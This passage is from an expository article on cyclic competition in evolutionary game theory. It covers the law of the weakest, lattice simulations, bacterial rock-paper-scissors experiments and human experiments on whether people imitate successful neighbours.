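Once rising temptation means that v1 is no longer the lowest rate, the likely survivor under the law is whichever of the cooperators and enforcers invades more slowly. With v2 = 1 and v3 = 0.8, raising v1 from 0.5 to 2 changes the likely survivor from defectors to enforcers. If v2 and v3 swap values, the same increase changes it from defectors to cooperators.

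### Small populations follow a different rule

With only three players, one of each strategy, the first invasion settles the outcome. If the defector replaces the cooperator, two defectors and an enforcer remain, and the enforcer eventually wins. M therefore survives with probability v1/(v1 + v2 + v3), which equals its share in the formula. Berr and colleagues call this rule the law of stay out, because the most likely survivor is the strategy that takes part in the fewest invasions.

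The two laws can favour different strategies. The next table applies them to the rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 from He and colleagues' simulations, where the slowest species beats the middle one.

| Species | Invasion rate | Share by the formula | Chance of surviving among three individuals | Chance of surviving in a very large well-mixed population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | close to 1 |
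| Middle | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.53 | close to 0 |
| Fastest | 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.13 | close to 0 |

The middle species has the largest share while all three survive, but in a large population it will almost certainly die out before the slowest one does.

Berr and colleagues found that the law of stay out roughly holds in populations below 20 individuals, and that results are mixed between 20 and 100. Even in much larger populations, the law of the weakest is far from certain to hold when the rates are close. Their approximate survival formula, with a constant fitted to one set of simulations, gives a species with rate 0.30 a 54 per cent chance of surviving against two rivals with rate 0.35 in a population of 10,000, and a 78 per cent chance in a population of a million.

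Population size also matters less when payoffs only weakly affect who reproduces. West and Mobilia (2019), in *Fixation properties of rock-paper-scissors games in fluctuating populations*, found that survival then depends on population size multiplied by the strength of selection, which measures how much payoffs affect reproduction. At a selection strength of 0.001, a population of 10,000 behaves more like a population of about ten. When population size fluctuated at random, the three species' chances of survival became more equal, but they did not coexist longer.

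Invasion rates can also fluctuate. West, Mobilia and Rucklidge let the fastest species' invasion rate switch at random between a high and a low value. When the rate was likely to switch a few times before the first extinction, that species' predator typically survived most often if the fluctuations were moderate in size. So if defectors are the fastest invaders, enforcers could survive more often when temptation fluctuates moderately than when it is constant or fluctuates widely.

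### How weak a strategy can be on a lattice

On a lattice, all three strategies can survive for a very long time, but a large difference in strength makes this harder. In the model where killing and reproduction are separate events, Menezes and colleagues estimated how far they could weaken one species before coexistence became less likely than extinction. The limit depended on mobility, the probability m that an individual's attempted action is a move:

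critical strength = 0.68 tanh(2πm) + 0.23

A species with a strength of 1 kills as readily as the others. By the formula, the limit is 0.32 when 2 per cent of attempted actions are moves, 0.61 when 10 per cent are, and 0.89 when a third are. Menezes and colleagues concluded that the three species cannot coexist if one has less than about a third of normal strength, whatever the mobility.

Their limit applies to lattices of 50 by 50 sites after 250 generations. In *Predominance of the weakest species in Lotka-Volterra and May-Leonard implementations*, Avelino, de Oliveira and Trintin (2019) halved one species' strength and measured how large a lattice had to be before that species became the most likely survivor.

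| Neighbours per site | 30% of attempted actions are moves | 50% of attempted actions are moves |
|---|---|---|
| Four | about 30 sites per side | about 110 |
| Eight | about 70 | about 370 |

Menezes and colleagues used eight neighbours, and their lattices were smaller than both thresholds for that case. Avelino and colleagues conclude that the small lattices and short runs explain why the weak species did not always survive. The earlier explanation, that single-step replacement behaves differently, is therefore unnecessary.

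On a large enough lattice, all three species can coexist even when one is much weaker than the others. In the single-step model, Avelino and colleagues gradually reduced one species' strength from 1 to 0.01 on a lattice of 1,000 by 1,000 sites. All three species persisted, and their shares closely matched the formula. At a strength of 0.01, the formula gives the weak species' predator 0.5 per cent of the population, or about 5,000 individuals on their lattice. On a lattice of 50 by 50, the same share is only about 12 individuals, which a small fluctuation could eliminate.

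The starting pattern also affects whether all three species survive. Menezes and colleagues began some simulations with each species in its own band. The weak species' band narrowed until some of its prey slipped through and reached the third species, which the prey could kill. Rotating spirals formed where all three species met, and these spirals kept them all alive. In a simulation that began with circular areas instead, the weak species' area was too thick for its prey to cross in time. The weak species and the third species died out, leaving only the prey.

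### A weakened tit-for-tat takes over

In an imitation game, payoffs determine the invasion rates, so making a strategy less generous can make it the weakest. *The survival of the weakest in a biased donation game* shows how this weakened strategy can eliminate the other two.

A cooperator in this game gives its partner a benefit of 1 at a cost of r to itself. Tit-for-tat (TFT) players give nothing to defectors. With other partners, they multiply both the cost and the benefit by a bias parameter, which is θC for a plain cooperator and θT for another TFT player. The numbers below are for r = 0.1 and θC = 1.5.

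| | Against C | Against D | Against TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| C earns | 1 − r = 0.9 | −r = −0.1 | θC − r = 1.4 |
| D earns | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| TFT earns | 1 − θC·r = 0.85 | 0 | θT(1 − r) = 0.9·θT |

The simulations used a square lattice of 600 by 600 players and started with equal numbers of the three strategies in random positions. Players compared their average payoff from four neighbours instead of the sum, so a noise of K = 0.1 has the same effect as K = 0.4 in the models that add up payoffs.

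When θT = 1, TFT players give one another as much as plain cooperators give everyone, and the three strategies coexist in a cycle. When θT = 0.1, TFT players give one another a tenth as much. Their share first falls very low, but they eventually take over the whole lattice.

The effect of the lower bias is visible at a straight border. These probabilities are calculated here from the payoffs and the imitation rule.

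| Player and the neighbour it compares itself with | Chance of switching at θT = 1 | Chance of switching at θT = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| TFT player facing a cooperator | 0.80 | 0.999 |
| Defector facing a TFT player | 0.999 | 0.66 |

When TFT players earn less from each other, cooperators invade them more easily, and TFT players invade defectors more slowly. The takeover then happens in two stages.

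First, the regions where all three strategies keep replacing one another die out. As described earlier, cooperators overrun the TFT players near them and then lose to defectors.

A few TFT clusters survive because no cooperators reach them. In the second stage, these clusters spread slowly among the defectors. A TFT player with no cooperators nearby never earns less than a neighbouring defector, and it earns slightly more if it has another TFT player beside it. The slow start helps because a faster-growing cluster would be more likely to meet cooperators before the cooperators had died out.

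The result resembles the law of the weakest, since TFT invades more slowly than the other two strategies but still takes over. Cooperators, which invade TFT, die out first, and TFT then replaces the defectors. This takeover requires spatial structure, because in a well-mixed population every TFT player meets cooperators and no group of TFT players can avoid them. A well-mixed population of only TFT players can resist cooperators only if θT(1 − r) exceeds θC − r, which requires a θT above 1.56 at these values. The paper's well-mixed equations predict continued cycling at both θT = 1 and θT = 0.1.

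Even on the lattice, TFT's takeover holds only because players change strategy solely by imitation, so cooperators cannot return once they die out. By the payoff matrix, a single cooperator who reappeared among TFT players would earn 1.4 on average, while the TFT players beside it would earn 0.28. The cooperator would spread, and defectors could then invade its descendants. Adding a small mutation rate would test whether the takeover lasts.

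Although defection has disappeared, the winning TFT players each earn only θT(1 − r) per encounter, or 0.09, which is a tenth of the 0.9 that players in a population of plain cooperators would earn.

In this game too, defectors can disappear when the dilemma becomes harsher. With a low θT and a high θC, cooperators and defectors share the lattice at r = 0.01, but the weakened TFT players eliminate both at r = 0.1 and r = 0.2. If payoffs are rescaled so that mutual cooperation yields 1, raising r from 0.01 to 0.1 increases the temptation from 1.01 to 1.11 and lowers the sucker's payoff from −0.01 to −0.11. At r = 0.01, TFT players probably fail to take over because cooperators can survive among defectors and so remain a threat to TFT clusters everywhere.

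### With four strategies, pairs compete

The law of the weakest fails when a fourth strategy is added to the cycle. *Cyclic competition of four species* (Case, Durney and colleagues, 2010) stud­ies a well-mixed population in which species 1 replaces species 2, 2 replaces 3, 3 replaces 4, and 4 replaces 1. Species 1 and 3 do not compete directly, and neither do 2 and 4. Usually, only one of these pairs survives.

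The winning pair is the one whose invasion rates have the larger product. To see why, let k1 to k4 be the rates and x1 to x4 the shares. The proportional growth rates of species 1 and 3 are

species 1: k1·x2 − k4·x4

species 3: k3·x4 − k2·x2

Multiplying the first growth rate by k2 and the second by k1, then adding them, cancels the x2 terms and leaves (k1·k3 − k2·k4)·x4. If k1·k3 is larger than k2·k4, this weighted sum stays positive as long as species 4 survives. The same reasoning shows that species 2 and 4 decline together.

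Case and colleagues tested an extreme example with 1,000 individuals and rates of 0.1, 0.0001, 0.1 and 0.7999 for species 1 to 4. Multiplying the rates within each pair gives 0.01 for species 1 and 3 and about 0.00008 for species 2 and 4. Species 1 and 3 won about 90 per cent of 10,000 runs. Species 2 was by far the weakest, yet it survived in only about 10 per cent of runs. Species 4 was the strongest, but it died out in most runs because its partner was so weak.

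Chance decides the winner if the products are equal, and it also matters more in small populations. In *Stochastic evolution of four species in cyclic competition*, Durney, Case and colleagues (2012) exactly solved the case of four individuals, one of each species. With equal rates, a single species survives with probability 4/9 and a pair with probability 5/9.

Case and colleagues propose that in cycles of three or four species, the prey of the prey of the weakest species is most at risk. The weakest species leaves its prey plentiful, and that prey then eliminates its own prey. In a cycle of three, the eliminated species is the predator of the weakest, so the weakest becomes the sole survivor. In a cycle of four, the eliminated species is the partner of the weakest, so the weakest does not benefit. *Saddles, Arrows, and Spirals* (2011) adds that the prey of the prey of the strongest species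 is the most likely to survive.

In a simple loop of four strategies rather than three, a higher temptation that speeds up the defectors' invasions helps defectors and their partner win, because it raises the product of the pair's invasion rates. This agrees with Szolnoki and Perc's two-population model, where a higher temptation made the defectors it applied to more common.

### Between three strategies and four

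A new strategy may interact only weakly with the others at first. Murdie, Abrams and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Parity in Cyclically Competing Communities*, modelled how a newcomer gradually joins a cycle in a well-mixed population, where species grow, limit their own growth by crowding, and suppress their competitors. Species 2 suppresses species 1, species 3 suppresses species 2, and species 1 suppresses both species 3 and the newcomer, species 4. Species 4 gradually replaces species 1 as the suppressor of species 3. A parameter ε measures how far this has gone, from 0 for the original three-species cycle to 1 for a four-species cycle.

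With strong competition, the original three species take turns dominating, each for longer than the last. A complete loop of four species instead settles on one of two pairs, depending on the starting numbers. The table gives the stable mixtures in between, calculated from Murdie and colleagues' formulas for a competition strength of 2.5.

| ε | Species in the stable mixtures |
|---|---|
| below 0.17 | none |
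| 0.17 to 0.30 | all four |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | 2, 3 and 4 |
| 0.40 to 0.42 | 2 and 4 |
| 0.42 to 0.76 | either 2 and 4, or 1, 2 and 3 |
| above 0.76 | either 2 and 4, or 1 and 3 |

The fourth species can therefore turn an unstable cycle into a stable mixture when its role is small, but a larger role can eliminate one of the cycle's original species, even though that species still suppresses others.

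### Odd and even numbers on a lattice

More strategies can survive together on a lattice, so a weak strategy's performance can be judged by its share of the population. Avelino, de Oliveira and Trintin (2020) simulated four species on lattices of 2,000 by 2,000 sites in *Performance of weak species in the simplest generalization of the rock-paper-scissors model*. Species on opposite sides of their cycle killed each other, which partners in the simple loop do not do.

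When Avelino and colleagues weakened one species, its prey became the most common. When they weakened two species on opposite sides of the cycle, the two strong species had a clear advantage. Across all the combinations they tried, weak species did not do systematically better or worse than strong ones. On smaller lattices, the usual survivor was the prey of whichever species died out first.

They conjectured that weakness would bring no overall advantage with more than four species either, but their next study, *Impact of parity in rock-paper-scissors type models* (2021), contradicted this. In simulations of 3 to 12 species, a sufficiently weakened species was on average more common than a strong one for every number of species except four. The advantage was greater when the number of species was odd, most clearly with up to eight species.

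Results varied widely between arrangements, which the averages don't show. Weak species did especially badly in cycles of six or eight when every second species was weak. This alternation is impossible with an odd number of species, and the simulations with odd numbers had no comparably bad arrangement for weak species. But the study also shows that the result can depend as much on which species are weak, and on whether non-neighbours in the cycle also compete, as on the number of species.

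### Testing a hand-picked set of strategies

A cycle of three strategies may exist only because the modeller left out a fourth. *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* tests this in a prisoner's dilemma where players can first signal that they intend to cooperate. Sending the signal does not reduce a player's payoff, and the player can still defect afterwards.

A strategy specifies whether to signal, what to do if the partner signals, and what to do if the partner stays silent. These three yes-or-no choices produce eight strategies. An earlier model included only the first four in the table below.

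| Strategy | Signals? | If the partner signals | If the partner is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cooperator | Yes | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Conditional cooperator | Yes | Cooperates | Defects |
| Strategic defector | Yes | Defects | Defects |
| Plain defector | No | Defects | Defects |
| Suspicious cooperator | No | Defects | Cooperates |

Every strategy except plain cooperation and plain defection has a reasoning penalty deducted from its payoff in each encounter. On the lattice, cooperation stayed high up to a temptation of about T = 1.3 with the complete set of strategies when this penalty was small, but declined above about T = 1.15 with the original four. In a well-mixed population, defectors still dominated.

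At T = 1.02 and a reasoning cost of 0.06, the suspicious cooperator, which the earlier model had left out, helped sustain cooperation through a four-strategy cycle. Suspicious cooperators invaded plain cooperators, plain defectors invaded suspicious cooperators, conditional cooperators invaded plain defectors, and plain cooperators replaced conditional cooperators. At a reasoning cost of 0.02, seven of the eight strategies coexisted.

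The cycle of three strategies also appeared in the complete set, so it did not always depend on restricting the choice of strategies. At T = 1.2 and a reasoning cost of 0.18, conditional cooperators took the enforcers' place in a cycle with plain cooperators and plain defectors, and cooperation was common. At a cost of 0.1, strategic defectors replaced the plain cooperators in that cycle. They exploited conditional cooperators by sending a false signal but lost to plain defectors, who avoided the reasoning cost. Two of the three strategies in this second cycle defect, and cooperation was low.

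At a temptation of T = 1.02 and a reasoning cost of 0.15, only plain cooperators and plain defectors survived. At T = 1.2, conditional cooperators survived even though reasoning cost more. As in the loner game, the strategy that beats defectors persisted only when the dilemma was harsh enough. The study does not establish whether defection fell as a result. Cooperation still collapsed when temptation or the reasoning cost became too high.

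The set is complete only for players who never make mistakes, have two possible signals and follow fixed rules. Researchers have applied even this limited test to few of the games in which they found the reversal.

A simple calculation suggests that the smart-cooperator game might not pass this test. A selective defector would recognise enforcers (M) at no cost, cooperate with them and defect against everyone else. It would earn 1 + W from M, T from plain cooperators, and nothing from defectors or other selective defectors. It would therefore earn at least as much as a plain cooperator or an ordinary defector against every partner.

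At the test values of W = 0.3, G = 0.5, U = 0.2 and S = −0.1, a well-mixed population can settle at half M and half selective defectors, each earning 0.65 per encounter. A rare plain cooperator would earn 0.60 and a rare ordinary defector −0.10, so neither could invade, whatever the temptation. If recognising enforcers lowered the selective defector's payoff by more than about 0.045 per encounter, plain cooperators could invade. Simulation would be needed to tell whether the original cycle survives selective defectors on a lattice, but the calculation shows that the result may depend on leaving out players who cooperate only with those able to punish them.

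## Evidence from bacteria and from people

Experiments have produced rock-paper-scissors cycles in both bacteria and people. But the explanation for why defection can fall as temptation rises also requires players to copy neighbours who earn more, and people do this weakly, if at all.

### Three strains of bacteria, with and without neighbours

In 2002, biologists at Stanford and Yale tested whether three competitors in a cycle survive longer when each meets only its neighbours. They used three strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. One produced a toxin that killed the second strain, and the third was resistant to the toxin. The sensitive strain outgrew the resistant one, because resistance slows growth. The resistant strain outgrew the toxin producer, because carrying the toxin genes slows growth even more.

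The biologists kept the strains in three environments and moved a sample to fresh medium every 24 hours. To transfer colonies from a plate, they pressed it onto velvet and then pressed a fresh plate onto the same cloth, which preserved the colonies' positions. For the mixed plates, they pressed the old plate onto the velvet several times at different angles.

| Environment | Contact between strains | Outcome within a week |
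|---|---|---|
| Static plate | Mostly between neighbours | All three strains persisted |
| Mixed plate | Scrambled at each transfer | Only the resistant strain persisted |
| Shaken flask | Not limited to neighbours | Only the resistant strain persisted |

Each result comes from three replicates. In the biologists' simulations of a mixed population, the toxin producer eliminated the sensitive strain, and the resistant strain then displaced the producer. As in the models, the first strain to die out was the one that used to beat the eventual winner.

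Photographs of the static plates showed the resistant strain advancing into the producer's territory and the producer advancing into the sensitive strain's. They could not show the sensitive strain advancing into the resistant strain's territory because the two grew to similar densities, so the biologists inferred this advance from the sensitive strain's steady numbers. They stopped the experiment after about 66 generations because new resistant mutants were accumulating, so it does not show how long the cycle would have lasted.

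Coexistence depends on more than local contact. In *Chemical warfare and survival strategies in bacterial range expansions*, Weber, Poxleitner and colleagues (2014) studied a toxin-producing, a sensitive and a resistant strain of *E. coli* in colonies spreading into empty space. Whether all three survived depended on the starting mixture, the strains' growth rates and the range of the toxin.

The 2002 experiment did not test the effect of temptation, because it used the same three strains throughout and so could not show what happens when one of them invades faster. Bacteria also reproduce instead of copying one another as the players in the models do, so a strain that grows faster spreads without comparing its success with a neighbour's.

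### When one strain is weaker than the others

Liao, Miano and colleagues (2020), in *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions*, engineered a cycle of three *E. coli* strains, each of which killed the next with a different toxin. In pairwise contests, the red strain eliminated green before day 5, green eliminated blue by day 6, and blue took 7 days to eliminate red. Blue was therefore the weakest. The strains grew at similar rates, so blue was weaker at killing, which is the kind of weakness that helped a species in Avelino and colleagues' simulations.

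Liao and colleagues mixed equal amounts of the three strains and spread them on plates at five densities. Blue took over four of the plates. On the fifth, a small patch of green survived red's first attack, and all three strains were still present when the experiment ended after 30 days, with blue the most common. Blue also won when a robot placed the colonies in a regular grid.

Blue was the weakest strain, but it also killed red, the strongest, and either fact could have explained its success. To separate the two explanations, Liao and colleagues reversed the cycle by swapping the strains' immunity genes. Red now killed blue, blue killed green and green killed red. Blue won again, although it no longer killed the strongest strain.

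The share formula and the law of the weakest make different predictions for the reversed cycle. If we assume that each toxin's invasion rate is one divided by the number of days it took to eliminate its victim, the share formula predicts that green will have the largest share, 39 per cent, and blue will have 33 per cent. This is a rough calculation that is not in the paper. Blue actually took over, which fits the law of the weakest.

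The evidence is limited because Liao and colleagues ran each density only once. Their computer model also suggests that the weakest strain does not always win. With red's and blue's toxin strengths fixed, blue won when green's toxin was nearly as strong as red's, but green usually won when its toxin was nearly as weak as blue's. At intermediate strengths, all three could coexist. Red never won from a grid pattern, but it could win if it started at the centre of concentric rings, where green shielded it from blue.

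The closest bacterial counterpart to raising the temptation would be to strengthen only one of the three toxins. If red killed green faster, blue should benefit and red should become rarer, as long as all three strains survived. Liao and colleagues varied toxin strength only in their computer model, but a strain whose toxin production could be adjusted chemically would allow a direct test on plates.

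### Students who could decline to play

In 2003, researchers in Germany looked for the loner cycle in people. They divided 280 biology students into 20 groups of 14. In each round, a computer chose six members of a group, who could either take a fixed €1.25 or join a public goods game. Those who joined then chose whether to contribute €1.25 to a pot, which the researchers multiplied by 3.6 and shared equally among everyone who had joined.

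For the first seven rounds, the students saw false results that made one choice look the most common. In round eight, they tended to make the choice that beats it. When defection had appeared most common, most students declined to play. When declining had appeared most common, cooperation was the most common choice, and when cooperation had appeared most common, defection was. The students saw accurate results for the next 50 rounds. When the most common choice changed in those rounds, it changed to the one that beats it, as predicted, significantly more often than to the other.

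These students' cycle depended on group size rather than on clusters, because they had no fixed neighbours. When many people decline to play, the remaining groups are small, and in a group of three each euro contributed returns €1.20 to the contributor. Cooperation is then profitable, which attracts more players and makes the groups large enough for defectors to exploit.

The multiplier never changed, so the experiment did not test the effect of temptation, but the theory behind it predicts one. In equilibrium, players who join must earn as much on average as those who decline. Each contribution gives the group a net gain of r − 1 times its value, where r is the multiplier, so cooperators must make up 1/(r − 1) of those who join. Cooperators and defectors must also earn the same, which determines the number of loners. The table compares the students' choices in the last 15 rounds with predictions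 calculated here for groups of six.

| Multiplier | Loners | Cooperators | Defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6, observed | 32% | 29% | 39% |
| 3.6, predicted | 42% | 22% | 35% |
| 3, predicted | 57% | 22% | 22% |
| 2.5, predicted | 73% | 18% | 9% |

A lower multiplier makes it more tempting to withhold a contribution, yet the predicted share of defectors falls by three-quarters between the second row and the last. Repeating the experiment at a multiplier of 2.5 would test whether defection can fall as temptation rises without a lattice. The result would not isolate the effect of temptation, because a lower multiplier also reduces what cooperators gain over loners.

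### Harsher fines and larger rewards for inspectors

In theory, a harsher fine in the inspection game reduces inspection and leaves crime unchanged. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, tested this with 196 people and found that harsher fines reduced both inspection and crime. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, describe the design in detail.

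Participants first earned money in a quiz and then kept the role of citizen or inspector for 30 rounds. In each round, the computer put them in new groups of two citizens and two inspectors. A citizen could steal from the other citizen, in which case the thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. Each inspector could spend 5 points to check one citizen and received 10 for catching a theft. The fine was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. Some sessions started with the low fine and others with the high one.

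| | Predicted at a fine of 6 | Predicted at a fine of 25 | What happened at the higher fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 83% | 20% | Fell, but by less than predicted |
| Theft | 50% | 50% | Fell |

The gain from theft stayed at 5 points, so this did not test temptation directly either. But the predicted rate of inspection depends only on the gain divided by the fine. Lowering the fine from 25 to 6 changes that ratio as much as raising the gain from 5 to about 21 would. If people respond to the ratio, a larger gain should bring more inspection, as the theory predicts, but also more theft.

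A second experiment, with 200 participants, changed the inspectors' incentives instead. According to the theory, a larger reward for catching thieves should reduce theft and leave inspection unchanged. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, found that theft did fall, but inspectors also inspected more.

In both experiments, people responded to their own payoffs as well as to their opponents' behaviour. A mixed equilibrium rules out the response to their own payoffs. If people respond in the same way in a three-strategy game, a higher temptation will directly encourage defection. Defection could then fall only if enforcement grew enough to outweigh this effect.

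### People on a lattice

Three experiments are relevant to the copying rule in the lattice models. Participants on a lattice could see their neighbours' choices and earnings, and could decide however they liked. Their only options were to cooperate or defect.

*Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010) had students in Kiel, Cologne and Bonn play in groups of 16. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010) placed 169 students in Madrid on a single lattice. *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reported the largest experiment, with 1,229 participants in the Spanish region of Aragón. There, 625 people played on a lattice and 604 on a network where each had between 2 and 16 neighbours.

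The table covers the lattices with fixed neighbours. Its payoffs are rescaled for comparison with the models, so that mutual cooperation yields 1 and mutual defection yields 0.

| | Germany | Madrid | Aragón |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 240, in 15 groups | 169 | 625 |
| Lattice | 4 by 4 | 13 by 13 | 25 by 25 |
| Neighbours | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Temptation T | 1.5 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Sucker's payoff S | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
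| Cooperation by the end | about 15% | about 20% | about 30% |

In each case, more than half of the players cooperated at first, but cooperation soon fell. Fixed neighbours made little difference to the level at which it settled. In Madrid, cooperation stayed near 20 per cent when the computer reshuffled the players after every round. In Aragón, cooperation changed over time in almost the same way on the lattice as on the uneven network, which many models had predicted would especially favour cooperation.

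These levels of cooperation are evidence against Nowak and May's rule, under which everyone copies the highest earner nearby. When Grujić and colleagues simulated that rule with their own payoffs and lattice, cooperation ended at zero or close to 100 per cent, never near the observed level. The observed levels are weaker evidence against the noisier rule used in most of the models described earlier. On a lattice with four neighbours, that rule eliminates cooperators when temptation exceeds about 1.1, so it predicts no cooperation in the German and Aragón experiments.

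### What people did instead of copying

Individual choices provide a better test. In Madrid, more than 70 per cent of choices matched what the best-earning player nearby had just done, but the rate was similar when Grujić and colleagues moved the recorded choices to random positions on the lattice a thousand times. With only two actions available, many matches occur by chance. In a questionnaire afterwards, nobody reported having copied the best neighbour.

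Players who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many of their neighbours had cooperated. Those who had just defected were unlikely to cooperate, and slightly less likely still if many of their neighbours had cooperated. Grujić and colleagues call this moody conditional cooperation. In the final part of their experiment, 91 of the 169 players fitted this description, 69 always or mostly defected, and 9 always or mostly cooperated.

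Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found the same pattern in Aragón. The differences in earnings that players saw around them did not predict their next choice. Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues then reanalysed all three experiments in *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*. They found no significant evidence that players copied their highest-earning neighbour or followed the pairwise comparison of incomes that most lattice models use.

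This is a serious objection to applying the reversal to people. In the models, a higher temptation speeds up the invasion of cooperators only because players copy neighbours who earn more. If people ignore their neighbours' incomes, the explanation fails at its first step. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues limit their conclusion to people and note that networks may still promote cooperation elsewhere, such as among microbes.

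### The modellers' replies

One reply is that people experiment too much for clusters to form. *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), a commentary on the German experiment, argues that this experimentation prevents neighbourhoods from supporting cooperation within the time an experiment can last. In the earlier simulations, frequent random changes of strategy likewise destroyed cooperation. However, Grujić and colleagues argue that much of the apparent randomness is deliberate, as when a player cooperates to encourage others or defects to exploit them.

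Other modellers have replaced the copying rule. Gracia-Lázaro (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, built a model from behaviour observed in earlier experiments. It predicted the same level of cooperation on very different networks as in a well-mixed population, and the Aragón experiment confirmed this. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) reproduces features of the Aragón data with players who weigh their own gain against the behaviour they see as normal in the group. These models explain the two-strategy experiments better, but they lack the copying rule that drives the three-strategy cycle.

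*Do people imitate when making decisions?* (Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020) offers the strongest defence of copying. In its experiment, 144 people in Brussels played 50 rounds on 4-by-4 lattices. Everyone saw their neighbours' choices, but only 80 also saw their neighbours' earnings. If people copy success, seeing those earnings should change how they switch between cooperation and defection.

The two conditions did not differ significantly in the distributions of cooperation and earnings, but they did in how players switched actions. The next table uses Grujić and Lenaerts's fitted equation to give the chance that a player changed action in the next round.

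| Payoff gap with neighbours | Earnings hidden | Earnings visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 29% |
| 10 points | 35% | 44% |

Large gaps therefore had more influence when players could see them. Players in the hidden condition could not compare earnings, so the increase there probably reflects the neighbours' choices, which also affect the gap. Grujić and Lenaerts conclude that people do imitate successful neighbours, and that comparing payoffs is a plausible rule for simulations. They acknowledge that a visible gap might instead provoke an emotional reaction.

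Even if this is imitation, it is much weaker than the models assume. On the rescaled payoffs, ten points is 2.5 times the reward for mutual cooperation, and a player in Lee and colleagues' model would almost certainly copy a neighbour with that advantage. The effect of visible earnings on switching in Brussels corresponds to a noise level of about K = 4, compared with K = 0.1 in their simulations. This comparison is rough because the fitted equation describes any change of action rather than the copying of one particular neighbour. It is still a reason to repeat the three-strategy simulations at much higher noise to see whether the cycle survives.

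### An experiment that would test the reversal

None of these experiments varied temptation in a spatial game with enforcers. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022) varied the incentive to defect across eight two-player games, none of which had a lattice or enforcers. Grujić and Lenaerts cite a 2018 experiment in which adding punishment to a network game reduced the benefits of having fixed neighbours. To test whether defection can fall as temptation rises, an experiment would have to vary the incentive to defect in a network game with punishment.

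Participants on a lattice could choose to cooperate, defect or enforce, using the payoffs from the main smart-cooperator simulations. Adding 1 to every payoff would prevent anyone from losing money in a round, and it would not change the differences between players' totals as long as they all have four neighbours. Separate groups would play at different temptations, such as 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8, with the other payoffs fixed. Four versions of the game would distinguish the possible causes of any change in defection.

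| Version | Prediction if the lattice explanation is right |
|---|---|
| Fixed neighbours, visible earnings | Defection falls and enforcement rises as temptation rises |
| The same, without the option to enforce | Defection rises with temptation or is already very common |
| The same as the first, but with neighbours reshuffled every round | Defection is very common at every temptation |
| The same as the first, but with neighbours' earnings hidden | The fall in defection is smaller or absent |

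The groups would have to be large, because a lattice of 16 people would be too small for separate clusters of all three strategies. Even on a 25 by 25 lattice, a strategy's share varies by about 12 percentage points through chance alone, by the earlier estimate for equal invasion rates. The researchers would need to run several groups at each level of temptation and average over many rounds.

The record of individual choices would be as useful as the final shares, because it would show how often cooperators beside defectors switch to defection, defectors beside enforcers switch to enforcement, and enforcers beside cooperators stop enforcing. If defection fell as temptation rose, but cooperators beside defectors did not switch to defection more often, something other than the proposed cycle would be responsible.
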